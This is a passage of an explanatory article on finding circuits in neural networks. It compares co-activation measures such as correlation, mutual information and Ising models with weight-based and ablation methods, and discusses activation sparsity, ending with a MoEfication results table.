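# Finding circuits in dense neural networks: co-activation, sparsity and weight-based methods

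## What is a circuit, and why look for one in neurons that fire together?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network recognises a dog or completes a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps, and it usually explains them in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that computes one particular behaviour. To find one, a researcher has to pick out the units and connections that matter for that behaviour from a network that may have billions of weights. An obvious first step is to group units that are active at the same time, as neuroscientists have long done with recordings from brains. Whether these groups are circuits depends a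 good deal on how artificial neurons work and how they differ from biological ones.

### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the output is

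a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation on that input. Activity in the earlier unit raises the sum if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The function f has to be nonlinear because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

For a long time the standard choice of f was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: f(x) = max(x, 0). Many language models use smoother functions. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced one of the most common, GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) notes that the BERT and GPT families of language models use it. The two functions nearly agree for large positive sums (GELU turns 3 into about 2.996) but differ around and below zero.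 A sum of −1 gives 0 under ReLU and about −0.16 under GELU. A ReLU neuron therefore outputs exactly zero for any negative sum, while a GELU neuron does so only when its sum is exactly zero, so anyone who wants to list the active neurons of a GELU network must first choose a cut-off.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps using a residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

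Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate along the stream. An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. A head compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each token so far, and copies a "value" from each token whose key matches the query well. An MLP layer works on each token separately and contains neurons of the sort described above, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

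This design complicates the search for circuits. Because layers only add to the stream, a neuron in layer 3 can directly influence a neuron in layer 30. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such a link a virtual weight, and compute it by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. They also point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and all of them have to pass information through the stream. A single dimension of the stream need not mean anything by itself, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

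### Circuits, features and ablation

The word "circuit" in its present sense comes from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network. Its nodes are neurons, or combinations of neurons, and its edges are the weighted connections between them. Almost any piece of a network fits that definition. Northeastern University's *Week 8* course notes give a narrower definition that is closer to present usage, in which a circuit is a minimal, faithful subgraph that implements a specific behaviour. "Faithful" means that the subgraph still behaves as the full network does when the rest of the network is disabled. A subgraph that has not been tested in this way is only a candidate circuit.

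Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an example small enough to describe completely. They trained a transformer on Python code, with most of its weights constrained to be zero, and studied how it closes a string. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on either opening mark, so it signals that a quotation mark is present. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it signals which kind. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Where the string should end, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9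 edges.

In that count, a node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the stream. An edge is one non-zero entry in a weight matrix. Other researchers draw the graph more coarsely and treat a whole attention head as one node, so the same mechanism can look large or small depending on what counts as a node.

Gao and colleagues used ablation to test whether these 12 nodes perform the task. Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with an uninformative value and observing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on some other input, and the choice can affect the result. Gao and colleagues froze nodes at their average activation over the training text. The network still did the task when they froze every node outside the circuit, but it did much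 worse when they froze only the nodes in the circuit. The subgraph was therefore both sufficient and necessary for closing strings, at least on the examples they tried.

Unlike the neurons in this example, many neurons have no single clear meaning. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a quotation mark. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic and consider them a problem because, if two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

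One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so that the features overlap. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer contains a neuron that detects cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

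Rarity matters because features that share dimensions can interfere when they are present together. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but must represent three features, so it assigns them directions 120 degrees apart. When feature A alone is present with strength 1, a later neuron that measures activity along A's direction receives 1, while neurons that measure along B and C receive −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap does no harm. When A and B are present together, the readings along A and B both fall to 0.5, and the later layer can no longer distinguish two strong features from two weak ones. A layer with many dimensions can represent far more features with little interference, because although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

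### Three things called sparse

The word "sparse" appears often in this literature and has at least three meanings. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that few connections have a non-zero weight. A circuit may also be called sparse because it has few nodes and edges compared with the network that contains it.

The string-closing network illustrates all of them, with quite different numbers for each. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Their activations are much less sparse, with 1 in 4 non-zero. Circuit size is separate from both. The circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, so even here the weights alone do not determine which edges belong to the circuit. Circuit size also depends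 on how much error a researcher will accept, since allowing more error means more nodes can be removed.

A dense network is one in which almost all weights are non-zero, and nearly every network in practical use is dense. If a stream of 1,000 dimensions feeds an MLP layer of 4,000 neurons, the matrix between them holds 4 million weights, and in a dense network each neuron receives input from almost every dimension. If only 1 weight in 1,000 were non-zero, the average neuron would have a single incoming connection. Weight density is a poor guide to how many units are active. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, so most of their neurons are unused at any moment, but Gao and colleagues count them as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are non-zero. A dense network may well contain small circuits, but its wiring has no visible gaps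 to show where one circuit stops and the next begins, so researchers look to the activations for help.

### Where the idea of firing together comes from

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some physical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. As *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* recounts, he then defined the cell assembly, a set of neurons and connecting pathways that act together, so that stimulating one pathway sets off reverberating activity in many others. The neuroscientist Carla Shatz later summarized the learning rule as "cells that fire together, wire together". If this is right, cells that an experimenter sees firing together have probably wired together and may belong to the same assembly.

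This inference needs care even for brains. Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, observe that simultaneous firing suggests a common cause, whereas a cell that systematically fires just before another may be driving it. Biological neurons communicate largely by spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, so an experimenter with fast enough recordings can tell which cell fired first. Timing gives no such evidence in an artificial network, because the layers run in the same fixed order on every input and an earlier unit precedes a later one whether or not it influences it. Training does not follow Hebb's rule either. The standard method, gradient descent, changes a weight in proportion to the sending unit's activation multiplied by an error signal at the receiving unit, so being active together does not by itself strengthen the connection between two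 units.

Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity from effective connectivity. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems, however it arose. Effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts on another, and estimating it requires an explicit causal model. They trace the idea of effective connectivity to George Gerstein and Donald Perkel's early attempts, in the 1960s, to interpret simultaneous recordings from several neurons. In an artificial network, the counterpart of functional connectivity is co-activation, the statistical association between two units' activations over a set of inputs. Identifying a circuit means claiming that some units influence others, which corresponds to effective connectivity.

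*Neuronal graphs* (Nelson and Bonner, 2020) explains how a functional map is made. An experimenter films a brain whose neurons glow as calcium enters them, identifies each cell in the film, and computes the Pearson correlation between the brightness of every pair. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Each neuron becomes a node and each correlation an edge. Since any two recordings have some correlation, every neuron at first connects to every other, which gives about 3.2 billion edges for the roughly 80,000 neurons of a zebrafish brain. The experimenter then discards all edges below a threshold and looks for clusters, called neural assemblies. One neuron may belong to several assemblies. The edges have no direction, because Pearson correlation is symmetric, and the graph's sparsity depends partly on the chosen threshold.

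Researchers accept these limits because they have little other evidence for most brains. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The technology site ixbt.com reports in *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) that this map took about ten years and contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and that a full map of the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, is beyond present methods.

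When scientists have both the wiring and the activity of neurons, they can check how well one predicts the other. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched films, then reconstructed the tissue under an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the resulting dataset, which has more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Using these data, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, within and across layers and areas. Similar neurons might connect more often just because they sit close together, so *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared 706 connected pairs with control pairs whose fibres run near each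 other without forming a synapse. The connected pairs were still more alike.

This is the best evidence for the co-activation idea, and it extends somewhat beyond biology. The study of the wiring rule found a similar pattern in recurrent neural networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) after training on a simple classification task. But although similar cells are more likely to be connected on average, an experimenter can't tell from this which ones are connected, let alone what they compute together.

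There is also independent evidence that artificial networks contain functional groups worth finding. Some image networks split a layer into parallel branches that cannot exchange information for a few steps. In one such layer of InceptionV1, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all 30 curve-related features in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this would be below 1 in 10²⁰ if features fell into branches at random. The branch also differs from its neighbours in the size of image patch it handles, which may account for part of the effect. Yet even in networks whose early layers have no branches, the weights between the first two layers separate colour detectors from black-and-white ones. This grouping was identified from the weights, without correlating activity.

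Researchers can always look at an artificial network's weights, which show how strongly each connection excites or inhibits. A connectome shows neuroscientists which connections exist but not these strengths, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights*. Researchers can also set any unit in an artificial network to any value, run the network again on exactly the same input, and compare the results.

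Co-activation is still appealing because measuring it only requires running the network on many inputs and recording its units' activations. It doesn't require choosing a behaviour in advance, and it avoids the long tail of small weights that Voss, Cammarata and colleagues found impractical to inspect one by one. But two units may have correlated activations because they receive the same input or carry copies of the same information, without either contributing to what the other computes. This raises the question of when a statistical association between units reveals shared computation.

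## Why does co-activation fail to reveal circuits when activations are continuous?

A unit belongs to a circuit because of its effect on later units. Statistics computed from activations alone leave out this effect, because a unit's activation depends only on what comes before it. The common measures of co-activation also differ in what else they ignore, and when activations vary continuously, the choice of measure can determine which units are grouped together.

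### Five measures of co-activation

Suppose a researcher runs a network on a set of inputs and records the activations a and b of two units. The simplest measure is a joint count, with some threshold t:

count(a, b) = number of inputs on which a > t and b > t

The count ignores how far each activation exceeds the threshold, and it favours neurons that are often on. Two independent neurons that are each on for 90% of inputs are on together for 81% of them. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2021) uses a weighted version, which sums the product ab over all inputs where both neurons are positive. Its purpose is to divide the MLP layers of a language model into groups of neurons, so that the groups a given input does not need can be skipped.

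Covariance corrects for how active each unit is on average. Writing E for the average over the inputs,

cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b]

This is zero for independent units, but it depends on scale. If one doubles a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function as before, yet the neuron's covariance with every other unit doubles. Pearson correlation removes the scale by dividing by the two standard deviations:

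corr(a, b) = cov(a, b) / (σₐσ_b)

Correlation measures only linear relationships. If one unit's activation is x and another's is |x|, and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, their correlation is zero even though the first completely determines the second.

Mutual information responds to dependence of any shape:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability of a pair of values, p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of each value separately, and for continuous activations an integral replaces the sum. The result is the number of bits of information that one activation provides about the other. It has no sign, so it does not distinguish units that rise together from units that alternate. It is also harder to estimate from limited data. A common approach is to sort the activations into bins, but the estimate then depends on the bin width.

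The pairwise Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, treats many units at once. The researcher first reduces each activation to s = +1 for on or s = −1 for off. The model then gives every pattern of on and off units the probability

P(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs, hᵢ adjusts how often unit i is on, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coupling Jᵢⱼ represents the association between units i and j that remains after the model has accounted for the other units in it. This is a maximum entropy model, meaning the least structured distribution that reproduces a chosen set of measurements. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, built such models for up to 120 neurons in the retina of a salamander. The pairwise version uses only how often each unit is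 on and how often each pair agrees, so it discards the size of the activations and any pattern among three or more units that the pairs do not already imply.

Two recent studies applied the Ising model to language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few learned features. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) adapted this procedure to attention heads.

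### A circuit whose neurons are never active together

Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When x is 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. When x is −3, the outputs swap. The two neurons together form the circuit because the network needs both to get every input right, but their co-activation count is zero because they are never active on the same input.

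If x follows a standard normal distribution, each neuron's activation has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a mean square of ½, which gives a variance of ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. The product of the two activations is always zero, so their covariance is −1/(2π), or about −0.16. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of about −0.47. The mutual information is exactly 1 bit, because one neuron's activation determines whether the other is on but gives no further information about it. The Ising coupling J has no finite value, because the probability of both neurons being on is zero only when J is infinitely negative.

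Suppose a third neuron has the same incoming weight as the first and an outgoing weight of zero. It also computes ReLU(x), so its correlation with the first neuron is 1, but it has no effect on the output. A method that groups neurons by correlation will pair the first neuron with this disconnected copy and leave ReLU(−x) by itself. Ignoring the sign of the correlation doesn't help, because 1 is still larger than 0.47. A cut-off low enough to include ReLU(−x) also includes the copy.

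The disconnected copy is an extreme case, but the reason it goes undetected is general. Take two neurons in the same layer, with incoming weight vectors u and v, and consider the weighted sums they compute before applying the activation function. The covariance of these sums is

uᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. The incoming weights and the statistics of the data both appear in this expression, but the outgoing weights do not. Zhang and colleagues relied on the same link when they tried a second way of forming groups, which clustered neurons by their incoming weights on the assumption that neurons with similar weights would be active together.

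Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared channels' activity with their effect on the output in the image classifier ResNet-50. They estimated each channel's contribution to the score of the top-ranked class, using methods that combine a unit's activation with the output's sensitivity to it. Over 50,000 images, contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined, so many channels were active without affecting the decision much. Contributions can also be negative, unlike ReLU activations, and some highly active units lowered the score. These contributions are gradient-based estimates for a single output, but correlations between activations don't measure effects on the output at all.

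### No natural cut-off between on and off

A GELU neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so how often two neurons count as active together depends heavily on the cut-off for "active". If GELU replaces ReLU in the absolute-value network, the two neurons output about 0.84 and −0.16 at x = 1. They are active together on practically every input if any non-zero activation counts, but never if only positive activations count. In a layer of 4,000 GELU neurons, counting every non-zero activation makes all 8 million pairs co-active on nearly all inputs, so the counts can't be used to tell pairs apart.

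This is usual in language models today. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models typically use GELU or a similar smooth function, SiLU, and that their activations are not strictly zero. Most also use gated layers, in which a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one from the smooth function and one that can be positive or negative. A neuron can therefore have a large negative output, and a rule that counts only positive values as on would classify that neuron as off.

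Engineers who want to speed up these models have to choose a cut-off anyway. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. They then look for the highest proportion of zeros at which the model retains 99% of its performance. This proportion varied considerably between tasks, generally rose with model size, and depended on where in the layer they applied the rule. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) instead calibrates a separate threshold for each weight matrix on about 20,000 tokens of text, and zeroes 40–50% of activations with little loss of accuracy. Both rules save computation with an acceptable loss of performance, but neither identifies a point at which a particular neuron switches from off to on.

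Xu instead called an attention head "on" when the largest attention weight it gave to any token exceeded the head's own median, so every head is on for half of the 2,000 examples. Two independent heads would both be on for a quarter, or 500 examples, so a large joint count is not by itself evidence that two heads are related.

Moving the cut-off can also create or remove an association. The earlier units that carry x and |x| show this when x is normally distributed. If each unit counts as on above its median, both are on for exactly 25% of inputs, the same as for unrelated units. If each counts as on only in its top tenth, both are on for 5% of inputs, five times the 1% expected by chance.

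Covariance and correlation avoid this choice because they use the activations as they are, but a researcher who wants groups still has to decide how much correlation is enough. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) drew a co-activation graph by connecting the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons in a layer, a threshold they describe as "empirically chosen". That is reasonable for the visual map they wanted to make, but if each connected cluster were treated as a circuit, the number and size of the circuits would depend on that percentage.

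### Shared inputs, direction and sign

Neurons in the same MLP layer have no connections to each other, so any correlation between them comes from their inputs. If two neurons receive the same signal, each with independent noise of the same variance as the signal, their total inputs have a correlation of 0.5 even though neither neuron affects the other. Neuroscientists face the same problem. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) calls it a "common input" error when researchers mistake the effect of an unobserved shared input for a direct connection, and reports that most naive methods suffer from such errors.

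The Ising model can help when the shared input is one of the measured units, because the coupling between two units excludes any correlation that the other measured units explain. In *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference*, Huang (2015) analysed what happens when the shared input is hidden. In the simplest case, two observed units have no link to each other, but each has a coupling of strength J to the same hidden unit. If the hidden unit is on half the time, Huang's formula gives a correlation of tanh²J between the observed units. For J = 1, this correlation is 0.58, and the approximate method Huang used infers a coupling of 0.87 between the observed units, although the true value is zero. An exact fit to the two observed units would still give 0.66, so only part of the error comes from the approximation. A chain of hidden units also produces a correlation between the units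 at its two ends. This correlation is (tanh J)ᴸ, where L is the number of links, so it shrinks as the chain gets longer but never reaches zero.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but they usually fit a model to only one layer or one type of unit. Xu's model contained only attention heads, so it left out everything else that might drive two heads at once, including the text itself and the MLP neurons.

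Neuroscientists have another way to allow for shared input. *Stimulus-dependent Maximum Entropy Models of Neural Population Codes* fits the pairwise model to the activity of cells given the stimulus, so that a shared response to the stimulus need not appear as a coupling between cells. This works because cells respond slightly differently each time they receive the same stimulus. But a trained network normally produces identical activations for the same input, so fixing the input leaves no variation to correlate.

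Like Pearson correlation, the other four measures are symmetric, so none of them indicates a direction. Xu's fitting procedure produces two estimates for every pair, one from predicting each head, but averages them. The order of the layers determines which of two units could influence the other, but not whether the influence would be excitatory or inhibitory.

The correlation between two neurons can even have the opposite sign to the weight connecting them. Suppose an early neuron computes a = ReLU(z) from a signal z, and a later neuron computes b = ReLU(2z − a). Both neurons output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so their correlation is 1. Yet the weight from a to b is −1, and removing a would double b whenever z is positive.

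Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a system they already understood, a simulated MOS 6502 chip with 3,510 transistors running three early video games. Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, and the overall pattern of joint activity was remarkably like that of real neurons, but it revealed little about what the chip was computing. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. It correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but in one of the games it missed the influence in the other direction. A microprocessor differs from a neural network in many ways, so the result is stronger evidence about the methods than about neural networks. Still, few other complex systems allow such a direct check against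 the right answer.

### Different inputs give different correlations

Because uᵀΣv contains the covariance of the inputs, the same weights can produce very different correlations on different data. In the absolute-value network, the circuit is the same whatever the distribution of x, but the correlation of −0.47 holds only when x is normally distributed. If x is 1 or −1 with equal frequency, the correlation is −1. If x is 0 on 98% of inputs and 1 or −1 on 1% each, it is about −0.01. If x is always positive, the second neuron never changes and the correlation is undefined.

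Mixing kinds of data can also introduce a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose two units vary independently on English prose and independently on computer code, but both are on average two standard deviations more active on code. In an equal mixture, their correlation is 0.5.

Xu ran the same clustering procedure on synthetic sequences with repeated patterns and on natural text. Xu then compared the resulting groups with labels for what each head attends to, such as the previous token, using the adjusted Rand index. This index is 1 when two groupings are identical and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the score was 0.193 on the synthetic sequences and 0.006 on natural text. For Pythia 1B, a dense model, the score rose from 0.202 on the synthetic sequences to 0.350 on natural text. Xu derived new labels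 for each set of inputs, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

Xu then divided the 2,000 natural-text examples into four groups according to which experts OLMoE had used. One group, with 637 examples, scored 0.191, while no group from ten random divisions scored above 0.151. The heads' co-activation therefore had some structure on part of the text, but that structure disappeared when Xu analysed all of the text together.

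### Changes of basis and superposition

The problem is more fundamental for the dimensions of the residual stream, because their correlations depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues described uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, and each matrix W that reads from it becomes WQᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the two changes cancel and every layer receives the same information as before, but the covariance matrix of the stream changes from Σ to QΣQᵀ.

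Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives new dimensions with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of zero. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to compress language models. It rotates the stream onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, and deletes the directions with the least variance. For any chosen depth, every such model therefore has an equivalent version whose stream dimensions are uncorrelated at that depth.

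Any invertible matrix could replace Q if transformers did not normalise the stream, but *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that normalisation narrows the choice. RMSNorm, a common method, rescales the stream according to its length. Rotations leave that length unchanged, so they still work, but stretching individual dimensions generally does not. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over all dimensions, which rules out most rotations unless one first rewrites the model to use RMSNorm.

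Training does not appear to produce preferred axes either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, and found that their residual streams differed approximately by a random rotation. So we have no reason to expect a correlation between, say, dimensions 5 and 12 in one copy to recur in another.

MLP activations can't be rotated freely, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. But each neuron can still represent several features, and this superposition distorts correlations between neurons as well as between dimensions. In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees from the first dimension's axis. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, the two dimensions have zero correlation, even though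 two of the features use both dimensions. If the feature at 240 degrees never occurs in the researcher's inputs, the correlation becomes −0.45, although the weights haven't changed and the remaining two features are still independent.

Knowing the right directions does not fully solve this. With all three features present, readings along the directions of the first two have a correlation of −0.5, because each reading includes interference from the other features. Most clustering methods also assign each neuron to a single group, which is a problem for neurons with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars may belong to one circuit for cats and another for cars, and its correlation with any other neuron is an average over both roles.

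Learned features are meant to separate these roles, but their co-activation is not easy to interpret either. Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature or colour. A sparse autoencoder may represent such a concept with a few features that are all active together, or with many features that each cover a small part of the range. Couplings between the features tend to be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Grouping features only by positive association would therefore find the first arrangement but split up the second, as it would the two halves of an absolute value.

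### What co-activation still offers

Co-activation still takes very little compute to measure. After running a network once on each input, a researcher can compute the correlations for all 8 million pairs in a 4,000-neuron layer with a single matrix multiplication. Ablating each pair in turn would require running the network on the whole set of inputs 8 million times. Co-activation can also turn up groups that nobody thought to look for, because the researcher doesn't have to choose a behaviour to guide the search.

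There is some evidence that these groups can be meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on artificial data they had built from concepts with known structure. The fitted Ising couplings formed blocks that matched the original concepts, even where the autoencoder had scattered a concept over many features. In a real language model, the method recovered concepts they had already identified with labelled examples, as well as new ones. They caution that the method becomes unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things. A group of features that represent the same concept is also not yet a circuit, because the features may all be in one layer and may not show how the network computes or uses the concept.

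For attention heads, Xu lists three possible explanations of a co-active group. The heads may perform a function together. They may respond to the same input but contribute little or duplicate what other heads do. Or they may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels. The couplings look the same in each case, so Xu treats a group only as a hypothesis and tests it with ablation. Xu's search also depended partly on a chosen task, because labels for known head functions helped set the number of clusters and pick the group to test.

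Used this way, co-activation gives a researcher a shortlist of candidates. It is much less useful for ruling units out, because a search that discarded every pair with a low joint count would lose ReLU(−x) at the first step.

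## Does co-activation say more when few neurons are active at once?

A neuron that outputs exactly zero is off under any cut-off, and it adds nothing to the rest of the network on that input. Sparse activations therefore ease two difficulties with co-activation, the arbitrary cut-off between on and off and the many small contributions that fall below it. They don't help with shared inputs or redundant copies. Researchers have grouped units by co-activation in two sparse settings (the ReLU layers of older language models and the learned features of sparse autoencoders).

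### What an exact zero means

An MLP layer adds the following sum to the residual stream:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the vector of its outgoing weights. When aᵢ is zero, its term disappears. If 200 of a layer's 4,000 neurons are active on an input, deleting the other 3,800 doesn't change the output for that input.

In a GELU layer, neurons that look almost off can't be ignored, because together they can still make a considerable difference. Suppose that every outgoing vector has length 1, that the vectors point in unrelated directions, and that 200 neurons output 1 while the other 3,800 output −0.1. The contributions of the 200 neurons add up to a vector of length about 14, and those of the other 3,800 add up to one of length about 6.

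A neuron with zero activation contributes nothing, but an active neuron may also contribute nothing, as the disconnected copy of ReLU(x) showed. That copy is active exactly when the original is, however sparse the layer. A neuron being off can also matter. At x = 3, the absolute-value network gives the right answer because ReLU(−x) is off. If that neuron output its average of 0.40 instead, the answer would be 3.40.

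Sparsity also makes it easier to detect that two neurons tend to be active together, but harder to detect that they exclude each other. If two independent neurons are each on with probability p, they are on together with probability p². Any two neurons with this activation rate can be on together at most p of the time, which is 1/p times the chance rate. This maximum is only 1.1 times chance for neurons that are on for 90% of inputs, but 33 times chance for neurons that are on for 3%. Two neurons that are each on for half of all inputs, but never together, have an on/off correlation of −1. If each is on for 3%, the correlation is only −0.03. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, chance alone would then predict about one joint activation, so finding none is weak evidence of mutual exclusion.

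### Where activation sparsity comes from

Ordinary training can produce sparse activations. In an untrained ReLU network, about half the neurons are active, since a weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive. In *MoEfication*, Zhang and colleagues counted active neurons in T5, a family of language models with ReLU layers, after fine-tuning them on particular tasks. In T5-Large, which has 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. The 3-billion-parameter version was sparser, with 80% of inputs activating less than 3%. Szatkowski and colleagues list several theoretical attempts to explain this sparsity, along with studies that relate it to the activation function and the amount of training data.

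Designers can also impose sparsity. One method adds a penalty, λ(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), to the error that training minimises. The penalty pushes every non-zero activation towards zero with the same force, however small it already is, so an activation stays non-zero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A penalty on the squares would push less as an activation shrank, and would leave many small values. A top-k rule imposes sparsity more directly, by keeping the k largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero. This creates some mutual exclusion, because one unit can enter the active set only when another leaves it, but the effect is tiny in a wide layer. With 512 units that are equally often on, the average correlation it creates is about −0.002.

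Most recent language models have neither ReLU nor an imposed limit, and their sparsity is a matter of how much a researcher can remove. In a gated layer, the output is

W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

where x is the layer's input, the W's are weight matrices, σ is the smooth function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Szatkowski and colleagues set small values to zero at different points in this formula, in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The product of the two bracketed terms tolerated the most zeros. The gate, σ(W_g x), was no clearer a guide to which neurons matter than the raw input x at the sizes they studied, even though the smooth function shrinks many of its values.

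This tolerance is weaker evidence than a true zero. A model may keep 99% of its performance because the deleted activations did nothing, or because other neurons carry the same information. Szatkowski and colleagues found signs of such redundancy. Larger models tolerate more zeros, and their activations varied along proportionally fewer directions.

### Grouping the neurons of a sparse layer

MoEfication uses exact zeros, since a computer can skip a group whose neurons are all off without changing the layer's output. To form the groups, Zhang and colleagues built a graph of each layer, linking pairs of neurons by their weighted joint count (the sum of ab over inputs where both neurons are on). They then used a standard partitioning algorithm to split the graph into groups of 32 neurons with strong internal links, which gave 128 groups for each 4,096-neuron layer of T5-Large. Reordering the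 neurons doesn't change the layer's output as long as every group runs.

For each input, a small network called a router then predicted the total positive activation of every group, and the layer ran only the groups with the highest predictions. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of forming the groups, with 20% of the neurons in use, on SST-2 (judging a sentence's sentiment), MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (reading comprehension).

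| Groups in T5-Large | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Clusters of similar incoming weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
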